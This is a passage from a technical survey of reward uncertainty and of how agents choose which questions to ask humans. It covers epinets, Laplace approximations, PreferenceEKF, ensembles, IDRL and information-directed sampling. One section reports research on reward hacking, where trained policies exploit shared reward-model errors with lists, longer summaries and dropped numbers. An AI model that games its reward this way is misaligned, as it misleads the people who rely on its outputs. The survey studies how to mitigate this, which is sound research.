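An epistemic neural network represents many functions at once by taking an extra input, the index $z$. Each random draw of $z$ gives a different reward function, and the variation between draws represents epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is the number of the member. Osband, Wen and colleagues instead attach a small network, the epinet, to a large one:

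$$r(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma_\eta(\phi(x), z) + \sigma_P(\phi(x), z).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the large network's output and $\phi(x)$ are its internal features. The epinet has a trainable part, $\sigma_\eta$, and a fixed random part, $\sigma_P$, which acts as the prior. The large network runs only once for each input, however many indices the agent draws. On ImageNet, a standard image classification test, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, even though it had fewer parameters than two of those networks.

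In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) put a reward head with an index on top of a frozen language model, Gemini Nano. Their agent stores the 3,200 most recent comparisons and, after each batch of 32 answers, trains the head on random samples of them, averaging the error over the index. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights helps keep the functions for different indices from becoming identical. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses a similar penalty to keep an ensemble of heads diverse.

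### Gaussian distributions over part of a network

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centered on the best-fitting weights. Its width depends on how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from the center. The cheapest version covers only the last layer, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x) = \theta^\top \phi(x)$. If $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two options in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the fitted probability of the human's answer, the inverse of the covariance matrix is

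$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. The uncertainty about a reward is $\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top H^{-1} \phi(x)}$.

With one feature and $\lambda = 1$, the uncertainty about the weight starts at 1. Suppose the human compares two options whose features differ by 2. If the fitted probability is 0.5, the comparison adds $0.25 \times 2^2 = 1$ to $H$ and reduces the uncertainty to 0.71. If the fitted probability is 0.95, the comparison adds only 0.19 and reduces the uncertainty only to 0.92.

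The agent stores the last layer and one square matrix, which has about 4 million entries for 2,048 features. After a comparison, it refits the weights and updates the matrix. Because refitting changes every $p_i$, the exact update requires recomputing the whole sum. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, avoids this by leaving out the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, so each new comparison adds just one term. The last-layer method treats the features as certain, so if two responses have the same features, it assigns them the same reward with no uncertainty about the difference, even if a human would easily tell them apart. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the approximation instead to LoRA weights, which are small matrices that developers add to a network's layers to fine-tune it with less compute.

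*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a Gaussian over 200 directions in the space of network weights. Its method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a network briefly on eight comparisons and records how the weights change. The main directions of change become the columns of a matrix $A$. Each reward hypothesis has weights $\theta = Az + \theta_*$, where $z$ is a vector of 200 coordinates and $\theta_*$ is the weights at the end of this training. The agent stores $A$, $\theta_*$, the mean of $z$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has 40,000 entries.

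The update uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Each human answer is a measurement:

1. Use the mean of $z$ to predict the probability $\hat{y}$ that the human prefers option 1, and find the gradient $h$ of this probability with respect to $z$.
2. Compute the gain $k = \Sigma h / (h^\top \Sigma h + v)$, where $v$ is the assumed noise in the answer.
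3. Add $k(y - \hat{y})$ to the mean, where $y$ is 1 if the human chose option 1 and 0 otherwise.
4. Subtract $k h^\top \Sigma$ from the covariance matrix.

Suppose $z$ is a single number, the difference in reward between the options, with mean 0 and variance 1. The predicted probability that the human chooses option 1 is 0.5, and its gradient is 0.25. With Zhou and Biyik's noise setting of 0.07, the gain is 1.89. If the human chooses option 1, the mean rises to 0.94 and the variance falls to 0.53. The agent can then discard the comparison. In practice, Zhou and Biyik repeat the calculation several times for each answer, because the gradient changes as the mean moves.

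On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, PreferenceEKF took about 12 minutes. An ensemble of five networks took roughly five times as long, a Laplace approximation over the whole network took 355 minutes, and Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer took 780 minutes. This comparison favored PreferenceEKF because the other methods retrained on all past answers after every query. PreferenceEKF also predicted preferences better than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods, and about as well as Monte Carlo. Choosing queries by information gain clearly helped the ensemble, but for PreferenceEKF it had no statistically significant advantage over random queries. The reward models had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

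### How well calibrated the estimates are

When a calibrated reward model gives the first option in a pair a 70 percent chance of being preferred, humans prefer it about 70 percent of the time. RewardUQ tested the calibration of four methods: an ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight sets of LoRA weights, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Laplace approximation on a linear head. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and the three training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. RewardUQ evaluated the methods on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs with known preferences.

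The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was typically below 0.10. Each method also produced upper and lower bounds on the preference probability, and observed frequencies typically fell outside these bounds by less than 0.04 on average. This average was much larger for the ensemble of heads with a 32-billion-parameter model that had not previously been trained as a reward model.

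A method can do well on these measures by being uncertain about everything. Very wide bounds would never be wrong, and a model that gave every pair a probability of 50 percent would have no calibration error, because the test counts each pair in both orders. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks methods by a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap.

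The linear head scored best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the training sets. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better if it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model, in this case on about 26 million comparisons. Increasing the model's size brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The evaluation used a fixed set of responses and did not test what happens when a policy trains against these reward models.

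### When all the models are wrong together

Training a policy against a reward model shifts the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. The measured reward can then keep rising while the true quality falls, a failure known as overoptimization or reward hacking. In 2023, two groups tested whether ensembles could prevent it.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of the human and trained five smaller models on its preferences. They then scored each response by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance:

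$$R_{\min} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar{r} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar{r})^2.$$

In one test, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses to each prompt from the policy and kept the one with the highest score. Neither score led to overoptimization, even after they reversed a quarter of the preferences in the training data. When they used reinforcement learning instead, both scores reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original policy.

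The five models in that experiment shared their pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied it. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. The 25 models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue.

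Ensembles were more useful when their members had varied pretraining. In a test of choosing the best of many candidate summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the baseline 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and one with varied pretraining raised it to 90 percent.

Even in the more diverse ensembles, the models shared errors. When an assistant was trained against one of these ensembles, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and omitted numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the models in an ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect that dropout and epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way.

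Adding more models does not solve this. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.8 and an individual part with variance 0.2. Disagreement between models reveals only the individual part. Averaging five models gives an error variance of $0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84$, and averaging 100 models lowers it only to about 0.80. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same limit for AI judges with related training, where each additional judge adds less information than the extra vote suggests.

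Later experiments suggest that more preference data or a wider range of models may not be enough. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and found that biases from the base models persisted. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four models from different developers while training one of the four on school math problems. Accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the average judgment kept rising. This result is limited evidence against ensembles, because one of the judges was the model in training and an average offers little protection against a single judge with a large error.

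### Seeking uncertainty and penalizing it

An agent can favor responses with a high $r + \beta u$ when collecting data and a high $r - \beta u$ when optimizing a policy, where $r$ is the estimated reward, $u$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $\beta$ sets the weight on uncertainty. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 2 with uncertainty 0.2, and another has an estimated reward of 1.5 with uncertainty 1. With $\beta = 1$, the first scores 2.2 for data collection and the second 2.5, so the agent should show the second to a human. For policy optimization, the scores are 1.8 and 0.5, so the policy should produce the first.

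Whether to seek or avoid uncertainty about reward depends on whether a human will correct the reward model's mistakes. During data collection, human feedback lowers the estimated reward of an overrated response. A policy optimized against a fixed reward model gets no such correction, so it learns to produce more overrated responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues accordingly use uncertainty to select responses for human comparison, and Liang and colleagues give an agent a bonus for visiting states where its reward models disagree. Coste and colleagues instead subtract the uncertainty from the reward, as does *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*.

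Training that is cautious at one stage can still lead to reward hacking at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied language models trained first on a fixed dataset, with a penalty for moving away from their original behavior, and then on their own new responses. A stronger penalty in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second.

Shared errors are a problem for both uses. If every member of an ensemble overrates lists by the same amount, the agent has no reason to ask a human about lists, and the uncertainty penalty does not stop the policy from producing them.

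## Choosing which question to ask the human

An agent with a posterior over reward functions may have hundreds of thousands of questions it could ask next. In most work on this problem, the agent shows the human two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and asks which is better. The answer carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of trajectories matters.

### Volume removal

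Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* because people often find it hard to demonstrate a behavior, such as a complicated movement of a robot arm, or to give it a numerical score. In this line of work, the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is usually a weighted sum of known features, $R(\xi) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$. For a car, the features might include its speed and its distance from other cars. The agent does not know the human's weights, so each possible list of weights is a reward hypothesis.

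If the human never made mistakes, each answer would eliminate every hypothesis that predicted the opposite choice, and the best question would split the hypotheses in half. Volume removal extends this idea to noisy answers. The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the answer. This is Bayes' rule without the final normalization, so the total is now less than 1, and the missing part is the volume removed. Its expected value for a query $Q$ is

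$$V(Q) = 1 - \sum_y \bar{P}(y)^2, \qquad \bar{P}(y) = \mathbb{E}_w[P(y \mid w, Q)].$$

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) uses a similar rule, which maximizes the smaller of the two volumes that the possible answers would remove. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of queries needed to converge. In a driving simulation, their method learned faster than methods that did not choose or construct their own queries.

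$V$ depends only on the average prediction, $\bar{P}$. With two options, $V$ reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the agent considers both answers equally likely, whatever the reason. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the human the same trajectory twice is therefore an optimal query. They also describe a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, a question few people could answer reliably.

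To put numbers on this, suppose the human is equally likely to prefer 2 or 8 meters per second, and the reward falls by 1 for every meter per second away from the preferred speed. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the following results:

| Speeds offered | Chance of choosing the first if the human prefers 2 | Chance of choosing the first if the human prefers 8 | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
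|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
| 2 or 8 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.975 bits |

If the two options are identical, either answer multiplies both hypotheses' probabilities by 0.5, so 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.25. This removes half the volume, but normalizing restores the original probabilities, so the robot learns nothing even though it could not have predicted the answer. The choice between 2 and 8 is just as unpredictable, but the answer leaves the robot almost certain which speed the human prefers.

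Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimization has many local optima, so a solver often stops at an informative query before it reaches the global optimum, which is a useless query. This does not always happen, and volume removal often got stuck when Lindner and colleagues tried it.

### Information gain about the reward

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the query with the largest information gain about the weights, which they write as

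$$I(w; y \mid Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(y \mid w, Q)\big].$$

As with the disagreeing reward models in the previous section, this rule subtracts the noise in the human's answer from the total uncertainty about that answer. The total is 1 bit for every query in the table. Noise accounts for the whole bit when the two speeds are identical, but for only 0.025 bits when the choice is between 2 and 8. The rule therefore favors questions that the human can answer but the robot cannot. It takes about as much computation as volume removal.

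In four simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions, information gain recovered the weights faster than volume removal. Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal, but information gain was still better. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, 15 in two simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, participants also compared the behaviors the robot had learned and preferred the one learned from the information-gain questions.

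*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines this kind of querying with demonstrations. The demonstrations provide an initial estimate of the weights, and the comparisons refine it.

The robot also needs to know when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues assign each query a cost and stop when no query's information gain exceeds its cost. They also offer a proof that choosing one query at a time comes close to the most informative sequence. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues note in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that Bıyık and coauthors later wrote that no guarantee was known for this selection rule.

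This rule gives every bit of information the same weight, whether or not it could change what the robot does. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a reward parameter that affects only a few trajectories. It may contribute as much entropy as one that affects nearly all of them, so the robot may ask as many questions about it.

### Maximum regret between policies

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random lists of weights for a simulated car and computed the best path for each, to see how errors in the weights affect behavior. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths fell into a few clusters, because many different weights led to nearly the same path.

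Their rule looks for two reward hypotheses that are both plausible and would each be costly to mistake for the other. If $\pi_1$ is the best policy under $r_1$ and $\pi_2$ is the best under $r_2$, the score is

$$P(r_1 \mid \mathcal{D})\,P(r_2 \mid \mathcal{D})\,\Big[\big(G_{r_1}(\pi_1) - G_{r_1}(\pi_2)\big) + \big(G_{r_2}(\pi_2) - G_{r_2}(\pi_1)\big)\Big].$$

The robot shows the human what $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ would do and asks which is better. Wilde and colleagues originally used ratios of costs, and later papers use the differences shown here. In the worked example from the first section, the two possible mistakes reduce reward by 6 and 14, so the score is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times (6 + 14) = 4.8$. The score is zero when two hypotheses have the same best policy, no matter how much their rewards differ.

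Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain over 10 queries to simulated users. In a driving task with four features, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but the two rules led to equally good driving. With more features, maximum regret brought the typical error close to zero by the eighth query, while the median path under information gain was still about 5 percent worse than the best one after 10. In a navigation task with 19 weights, neither rule learned the weights well, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly every trial after five queries. Information gain still had an average error of about 15 percent after eight.

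The questions were also easier to answer because the two paths differed substantially in cost. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated user chose the better path 94 percent of the time under maximum regret and 84 percent under information gain. Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule on people.

Maximum regret requires finding the best policy for every reward hypothesis under consideration, which may take a lot of computation. It also works only for comparisons of complete trajectories. Lindner and colleagues found that it performed worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported, but could not determine why because the original code was not public.

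### Information Directed Reward Learning

In *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lindner (2023) argues that active reward learning should aim for a good policy rather than a reward estimate that is accurate everywhere.

One way to pursue that goal would be to choose the query with the largest information gain about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues reject this for two reasons. The agent would need a probability for every possible policy, and there are usually far too many. It might also waste questions on deciding between two policies with almost the same return, where a mistake would cost very little. Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) instead asks about the difference in return between a few good candidates:

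1. Sample several reward functions from the posterior, typically five, and compute the best policy for each. This is called Thompson sampling, and it produces a set $\Pi_c$ of plausibly optimal policies.
2. Find the two policies in the set whose difference in return is most uncertain:
$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi' \in \Pi_c} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi') \mid \mathcal{D}\big).$$
3. Ask the query with the largest information gain about that difference:
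$$q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y \mid \mathcal{D}, q\big).$$
4. Update the posterior with the answer and return to step 1.

When the questions run out, the agent trains a final policy on the average reward function, and only this policy's performance counts. Information-directed sampling, a related method, also counts the reward lost during learning.

Steps 2 and 3 have exact formulas if the reward model is a Gaussian process, which gives the rewards of any set of states a joint Gaussian distribution. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the rewards and let $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{f}^{\pi_1} - \mathbf{f}^{\pi_2}$ be the difference in how often the two policies visit each state. The variance of the difference in return is $\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{v}$, and step 2 picks the pair of policies that maximizes it.

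For step 3, Lindner and colleagues treat an answer as a weighted sum of rewards, $\mathbf{c}^\top \mathbf{r}$, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A rating of one state has a single weight of 1, and a comparison of two states has weights of 1 and −1. Real comparisons produce only a preference, so for them the formula is an approximation. The answer reduces the variance of the difference in return by

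$$\frac{(\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{c})^2}{\mathbf{c}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{c} + \sigma^2}.$$

This does not depend on what the human says, so the agent can work it out for every query before asking any of them.

### The food-collecting robot

The two plausibly best routes of the food-collecting robot in the first section differ only in the apple and the corn. Suppose that one route collects the apple and the other collects the corn. In the order cherry, pear, apple, corn, the difference in visits is $\mathbf{v} = (0, 0, 1, -1)$. If the four rewards are independent with variance 1, the difference in return between the routes has variance 2. With noise of variance 0.1 in each rating, the information gains in bits are as follows:

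| Food to rate | About the reward, first query | About the routes, first query | About the reward, after rating the apple | About the routes, after rating the apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Pear | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Apple | 1.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Corn | 1.73 | 0.44 | 1.73 | 1.29 |

A robot that seeks information about the reward has no reason to prefer any of the foods at first. After the human rates the apple, the robot is as likely to ask about the cherry or the pear as about the corn, and it would need four queries to cover all the foods. IDRL asks about the apple and the corn, in either order, and can then choose a route. The two ratings reduce the variance of the difference in return from 2 to 0.18.

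If the robot could ask how much better the apple is than the corn, and the answer were equally noisy, a single answer would reduce the variance to 0.10. IDRL would choose that question first. Its formulas put ratings and comparisons on the same scale, so an agent can choose between kinds of query as well as between foods.

### How well it worked

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated answers. They first used grids of 100 squares with random walls and 20 objects of 10 types, where the agent had to find the object with the highest reward. With a limited number of queries, IDRL found better policies than choosing questions at random or by information gain about the reward. It also beat a rule that chooses the question expected to change the current policy the most, even if that change has little effect on the return.

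The largest gains came in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot had to move to a goal cell and stop. The human rated short clips of movement according to the robot's speed toward the goal. One version used a swimming robot and the other a four-legged robot called Ant. The table shows the regret after 20 queries:

| Method | Swimmer-Corridor | Ant-Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
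| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Expected improvement searches for the clip with the highest rating. This can mislead an agent, because a path with one excellent state may have a lower total reward than a path of consistently good ones. Choosing questions for their information about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random. Both approaches spread their questions over the whole corridor, including parts that did not help improve the policy. IDRL first selected clips near the robot's starting position, then clips farther away as the policy learned to travel farther. Its policies were much better, although its model of the reward was not necessarily more accurate overall.

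In the driving task that Sadigh and colleagues introduced, IDRL needed fewer queries than the other methods, but only slightly fewer than information gain about the reward. The reward in that task has only a handful of features, and most of them probably affect how the car should drive, so learning the reward requires much the same questions as learning the best policy. This explanation would fit the grid experiments of Bajgar and colleagues, where the two goals diverged only when the agent had few starting states.

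For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and used a Laplace approximation for its last layer. Computing new policies from scratch would take too long, so they kept training the same three candidate policies as the reward model changed. They tested this version on eight standard simulated control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons of short clips and five runs per task.

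On average, IDRL learned good policies faster than methods that chose queries at random or by information gain about the reward. It was clearly better in Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, and about equal in Walker2d. In a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, it did worse than random queries. Some of the difference may come from the clips available for comparison rather than the rule for choosing among them. IDRL could show clips from its candidate policies, which the other methods did not have. Removing those clips usually made IDRL worse but improved its results in a swimming task.

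IDRL is slow because it has to find candidate policies. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours when IDRL updated the candidates after every query, compared with two to three hours for the other methods. Updating them only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for Ant, but increased regret. The neural network version took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, four times as long as the alternatives. Lindner and colleagues recommend IDRL when human answers cost more than computing time.

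### Questions for more than one environment

The robot that never asks about the pear will have a problem if someone removes a wall and the pear comes within reach. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may be a poor way to learn a reward function for other environments, because it ignores whatever does not matter in the current one. They suggest choosing queries that lead to good policies across a range of environments.

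By contrast, *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies which rewards to label in a fixed dataset to improve the policy trained on it. The agent in this setting cannot learn a reward model, so it has no reward function to use in a new environment.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify what the agent should learn. The designer supplies a function $f(r, r')$ that measures how similar two reward functions are in their effects, for example whether they rank trajectories in the same order. The agent then picks the query after which two samples from its posterior should agree most:

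$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q\, \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\mathbb{E}_{r, r' \sim P(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D}, Q, y)}\big[f(r, r')\big]\Big].$$

The function $f$ can compare trajectories from the environment where the agent will eventually work, even if the human answers questions about a different one. In one experiment, the agent learned where a feeding robot should place a spoon by asking about one model of robot arm, and applied the reward to a different model. In another, it learned about writing quality from comments in a veterinary forum and applied this to a philosophy forum. In both, the method did better than choosing questions by information gain about the reward. However, the answers were simulated, and Ellis and colleagues measured how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones but didn't train policies on them.

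Because demonstrations in a second environment can resolve ambiguity left by the first, an agent can also choose where the human provides evidence. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to learn rewards that transfer. For each environment $P$, they compute a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ that measures how strongly the demonstrator's behavior would respond to changes in each part of the reward. Adding these matrices over past demonstrations gives the information collected so far, $\mathcal{H}_k$. The next demonstration comes from the environment with the largest

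$$g_k(P) = \big\|\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\, \mathcal{H}_P\, \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\big\|.$$

When only one parameter is unknown, this score is the information the environment offers about it divided by the information the agent already has. An environment that offers 1 unit scores 0.1 if the agent already has 10 units, and 0.5 if it has 2.

The agent first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward before choosing among them. Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments there are.

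In tests on sets of 100 random mazes, the method without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. The agent often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward.

In another experiment, Villin and colleagues trained the agent on 100 demonstrations spread over 10 environments and measured its worst loss across 1,000 new ones. When some of the 10 were much more alike than others, the worst loss was 0.13 with active selection and no warm-up, 0.20 with cycling and 0.24 with a single environment. When all 10 differed from one another to a similar degree, the worst loss was about 0.03 with both active selection and cycling.

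These environments were small and had known features, and the simulated demonstrator behaved exactly as the method assumed. Some of the loss in a new environment may come from parts of the reward that no number of demonstrations in the available environments can reveal.

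## Trading reward now against information about reward

IDRL and the other rules for choosing questions are designed to produce a good policy after the last question, without counting the reward the agent receives before then. This suits training in a simulator. But a robot that learns while deployed does no useful work while it asks a question, and may do harm while it tries something new, so it has to keep its total regret low throughout deployment.

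Researchers usually study this problem with a multi-armed bandit, which has no states. The agent repeatedly picks an action and observes an outcome. If $A^*$ is the best action under the true reward function, the expected regret of taking action $a$ once is

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}[r(A^*) - r(a) \mid \mathcal{D}].$$

The agent does not know $A^*$, so it averages over its posterior.

### Thompson sampling

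Thompson sampling dates from 1933. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes the usual implementation, in which the agent draws one reward hypothesis from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then updates the posterior and draws again. As a result, it takes each action with exactly the probability it assigns to that action being best.

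In the first section's worked example, the agent would take action A 60 percent of the time and action B 40 percent. The expected reward for A is 2 lower than for B. But if the agent sees the reward it receives, one trial of A reveals which hypothesis is true, and its expected reward from then on is 7.6 per step instead of 4. The method needs only one sample per decision, which could come from Monte Carlo sampling or a randomly chosen member of a reward ensemble.

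Thompson sampling's weakness is that it takes only actions that are best under some hypothesis. Suppose that one of 64 options always gives a reward of 1, the rest give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The agent can try an option, or it can ask a question that gives no reward but rules out half of the remaining candidates. Asking is never the best action under any hypothesis, because an agent that knew the good option would take it. Thompson sampling therefore never asks, and tries one candidate after another. It fails 31.5 times on average before it finds the good option, which six questions would have identified.

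### Squared regret per bit

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a method that can choose such a question. Information-directed sampling compares the regret of an action with the information gain $g(a)$ that its outcome $Y_a$ provides about which action is best:

$$\Gamma(a) = \frac{\Delta(a)^2}{g(a)}, \qquad g(a) = I(A^*; Y_a \mid \mathcal{D}).$$

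This is the information ratio, and lower is better. In the 64-option example, a question always has a regret of 1 and provides 1 bit, so its ratio is 1. The ratio for trying an option depends on how many candidates remain:

| Candidates left | Regret of trying one | Information gain (bits) | Ratio for trying | Ratio for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 4.7 | 1 |
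| 16 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1 |

An agent that always takes the single action with the lowest ratio asks four questions, which leaves four candidates, and then starts trying them. It loses 4 on the questions and 1.5 on failed trials, for a total of 5.5. No other plan does better in this example.

The ratio accounts for only one step ahead, so the rule is not always optimal. If each question also reduces reward by 0.5, its ratio rises to 2.25. The agent then stops asking at eight candidates and loses 8 in total, while a fourth question would have reduced the loss to 7.5. The rule also doesn't account for how much time is left. With 64 candidates and two steps left, an agent following the rule would ask twice and earn nothing, although trying two options would earn 3/64 on average.

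### Why a low ratio limits regret

Let $\Delta_t$, $g_t$ and $\Gamma_t$ be the expected regret, information gain and ratio at step $t$, and suppose the ratio never exceeds $\Gamma$. Over $T$ steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{\Gamma_t\, g_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{g_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma\, T\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma\, T\, H(A^*)}.$$

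The equality restates the definition of the ratio. The second inequality follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The last one holds because the information the agent gains about the best action cannot exceed its initial uncertainty about that action, measured by the entropy $H(A^*)$.

In the 64-option example, $H(A^*)$ is 6 bits. Over 64 steps, the bound is 19.6 for the lowest-ratio rule, whose ratio never exceeds 1, and 56.6 for Thompson sampling. The actual losses are 5.5 and 31.5, so the bound is loose but ranks the methods correctly.

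Russo and Van Roy also prove upper bounds on the ratio, assuming that rewards differ by at most 1 and measuring information with natural logarithms. For both methods, the ratio is at most half the number of actions. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the ratio is at most $d/2$ regardless of the number of actions, because each trial also provides evidence about other actions.

### Mixing two actions

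The full method chooses a probability for each action to minimize the squared average regret divided by the average information gain. Mixing at most two actions is always enough to reach this minimum. In the 64-option example, the best mixture gives one action probability 1, but mixing matters when a safe action gives the agent no information.

Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 half the time. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to the higher rate. The expected regret is 0.05 for action 1 and 0.20 for action 2. Action 1 provides no information, so its information ratio is infinite, and an agent that minimized the ratio over single actions would take action 2 forever, even as evidence against it accumulated. Information-directed sampling randomizes between the actions. It takes action 2 a third of the time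 at first, and less often if action 2 keeps giving low rewards.

An agent that values only the information from its next observation makes the opposite mistake and explores too little. One success raises action 2's expected reward from 0.35 to 0.46, which is still below action 1's 0.5. A single trial of action 2 therefore can't change the agent's choice, so the agent sees no value in the trial and never tries action 2. Russo and Van Roy tested a rule of this kind, the knowledge gradient, on bandits with ten actions that each pay 0 or 1. Over 1,000 steps, its average regret was 51.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 18.0 for information-directed sampling. Its regret was below 0.7 in the luckiest tenth of runs and at least 159 in the unluckiest tenth.

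The advantage over Thompson sampling is notable because each action in these bandits reveals only its own reward, a setting that suits Thompson sampling well. The method took much longer to compute, at about 11 milliseconds per decision compared with 0.025 for Thompson sampling.

### Information about the best action or about everything

Russo and Van Roy also describe a shop that shows a customer several products at a time. Suppose there are 64 types of customer, the shop can show eight products, and customers reliably pick a product made for their type. Thompson sampling draws one type and fills all eight places with products for that type, which would be best if the draw were right. It may need as many as 64 rounds to find the customer's type. Information-directed sampling shows products for eight different types and needs at most eight rounds.

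In another version, the shop can show its whole range at once and the customer always picks a favorite. The shop then doesn't need to learn the customer's preferences, because showing everything is the best action whatever they are. But an agent that values information about all the customer's preferences may withdraw the favorite product to find out the second choice, then withdraw that to find out the third. Russo and Van Roy avoid this by measuring only information about the best action.

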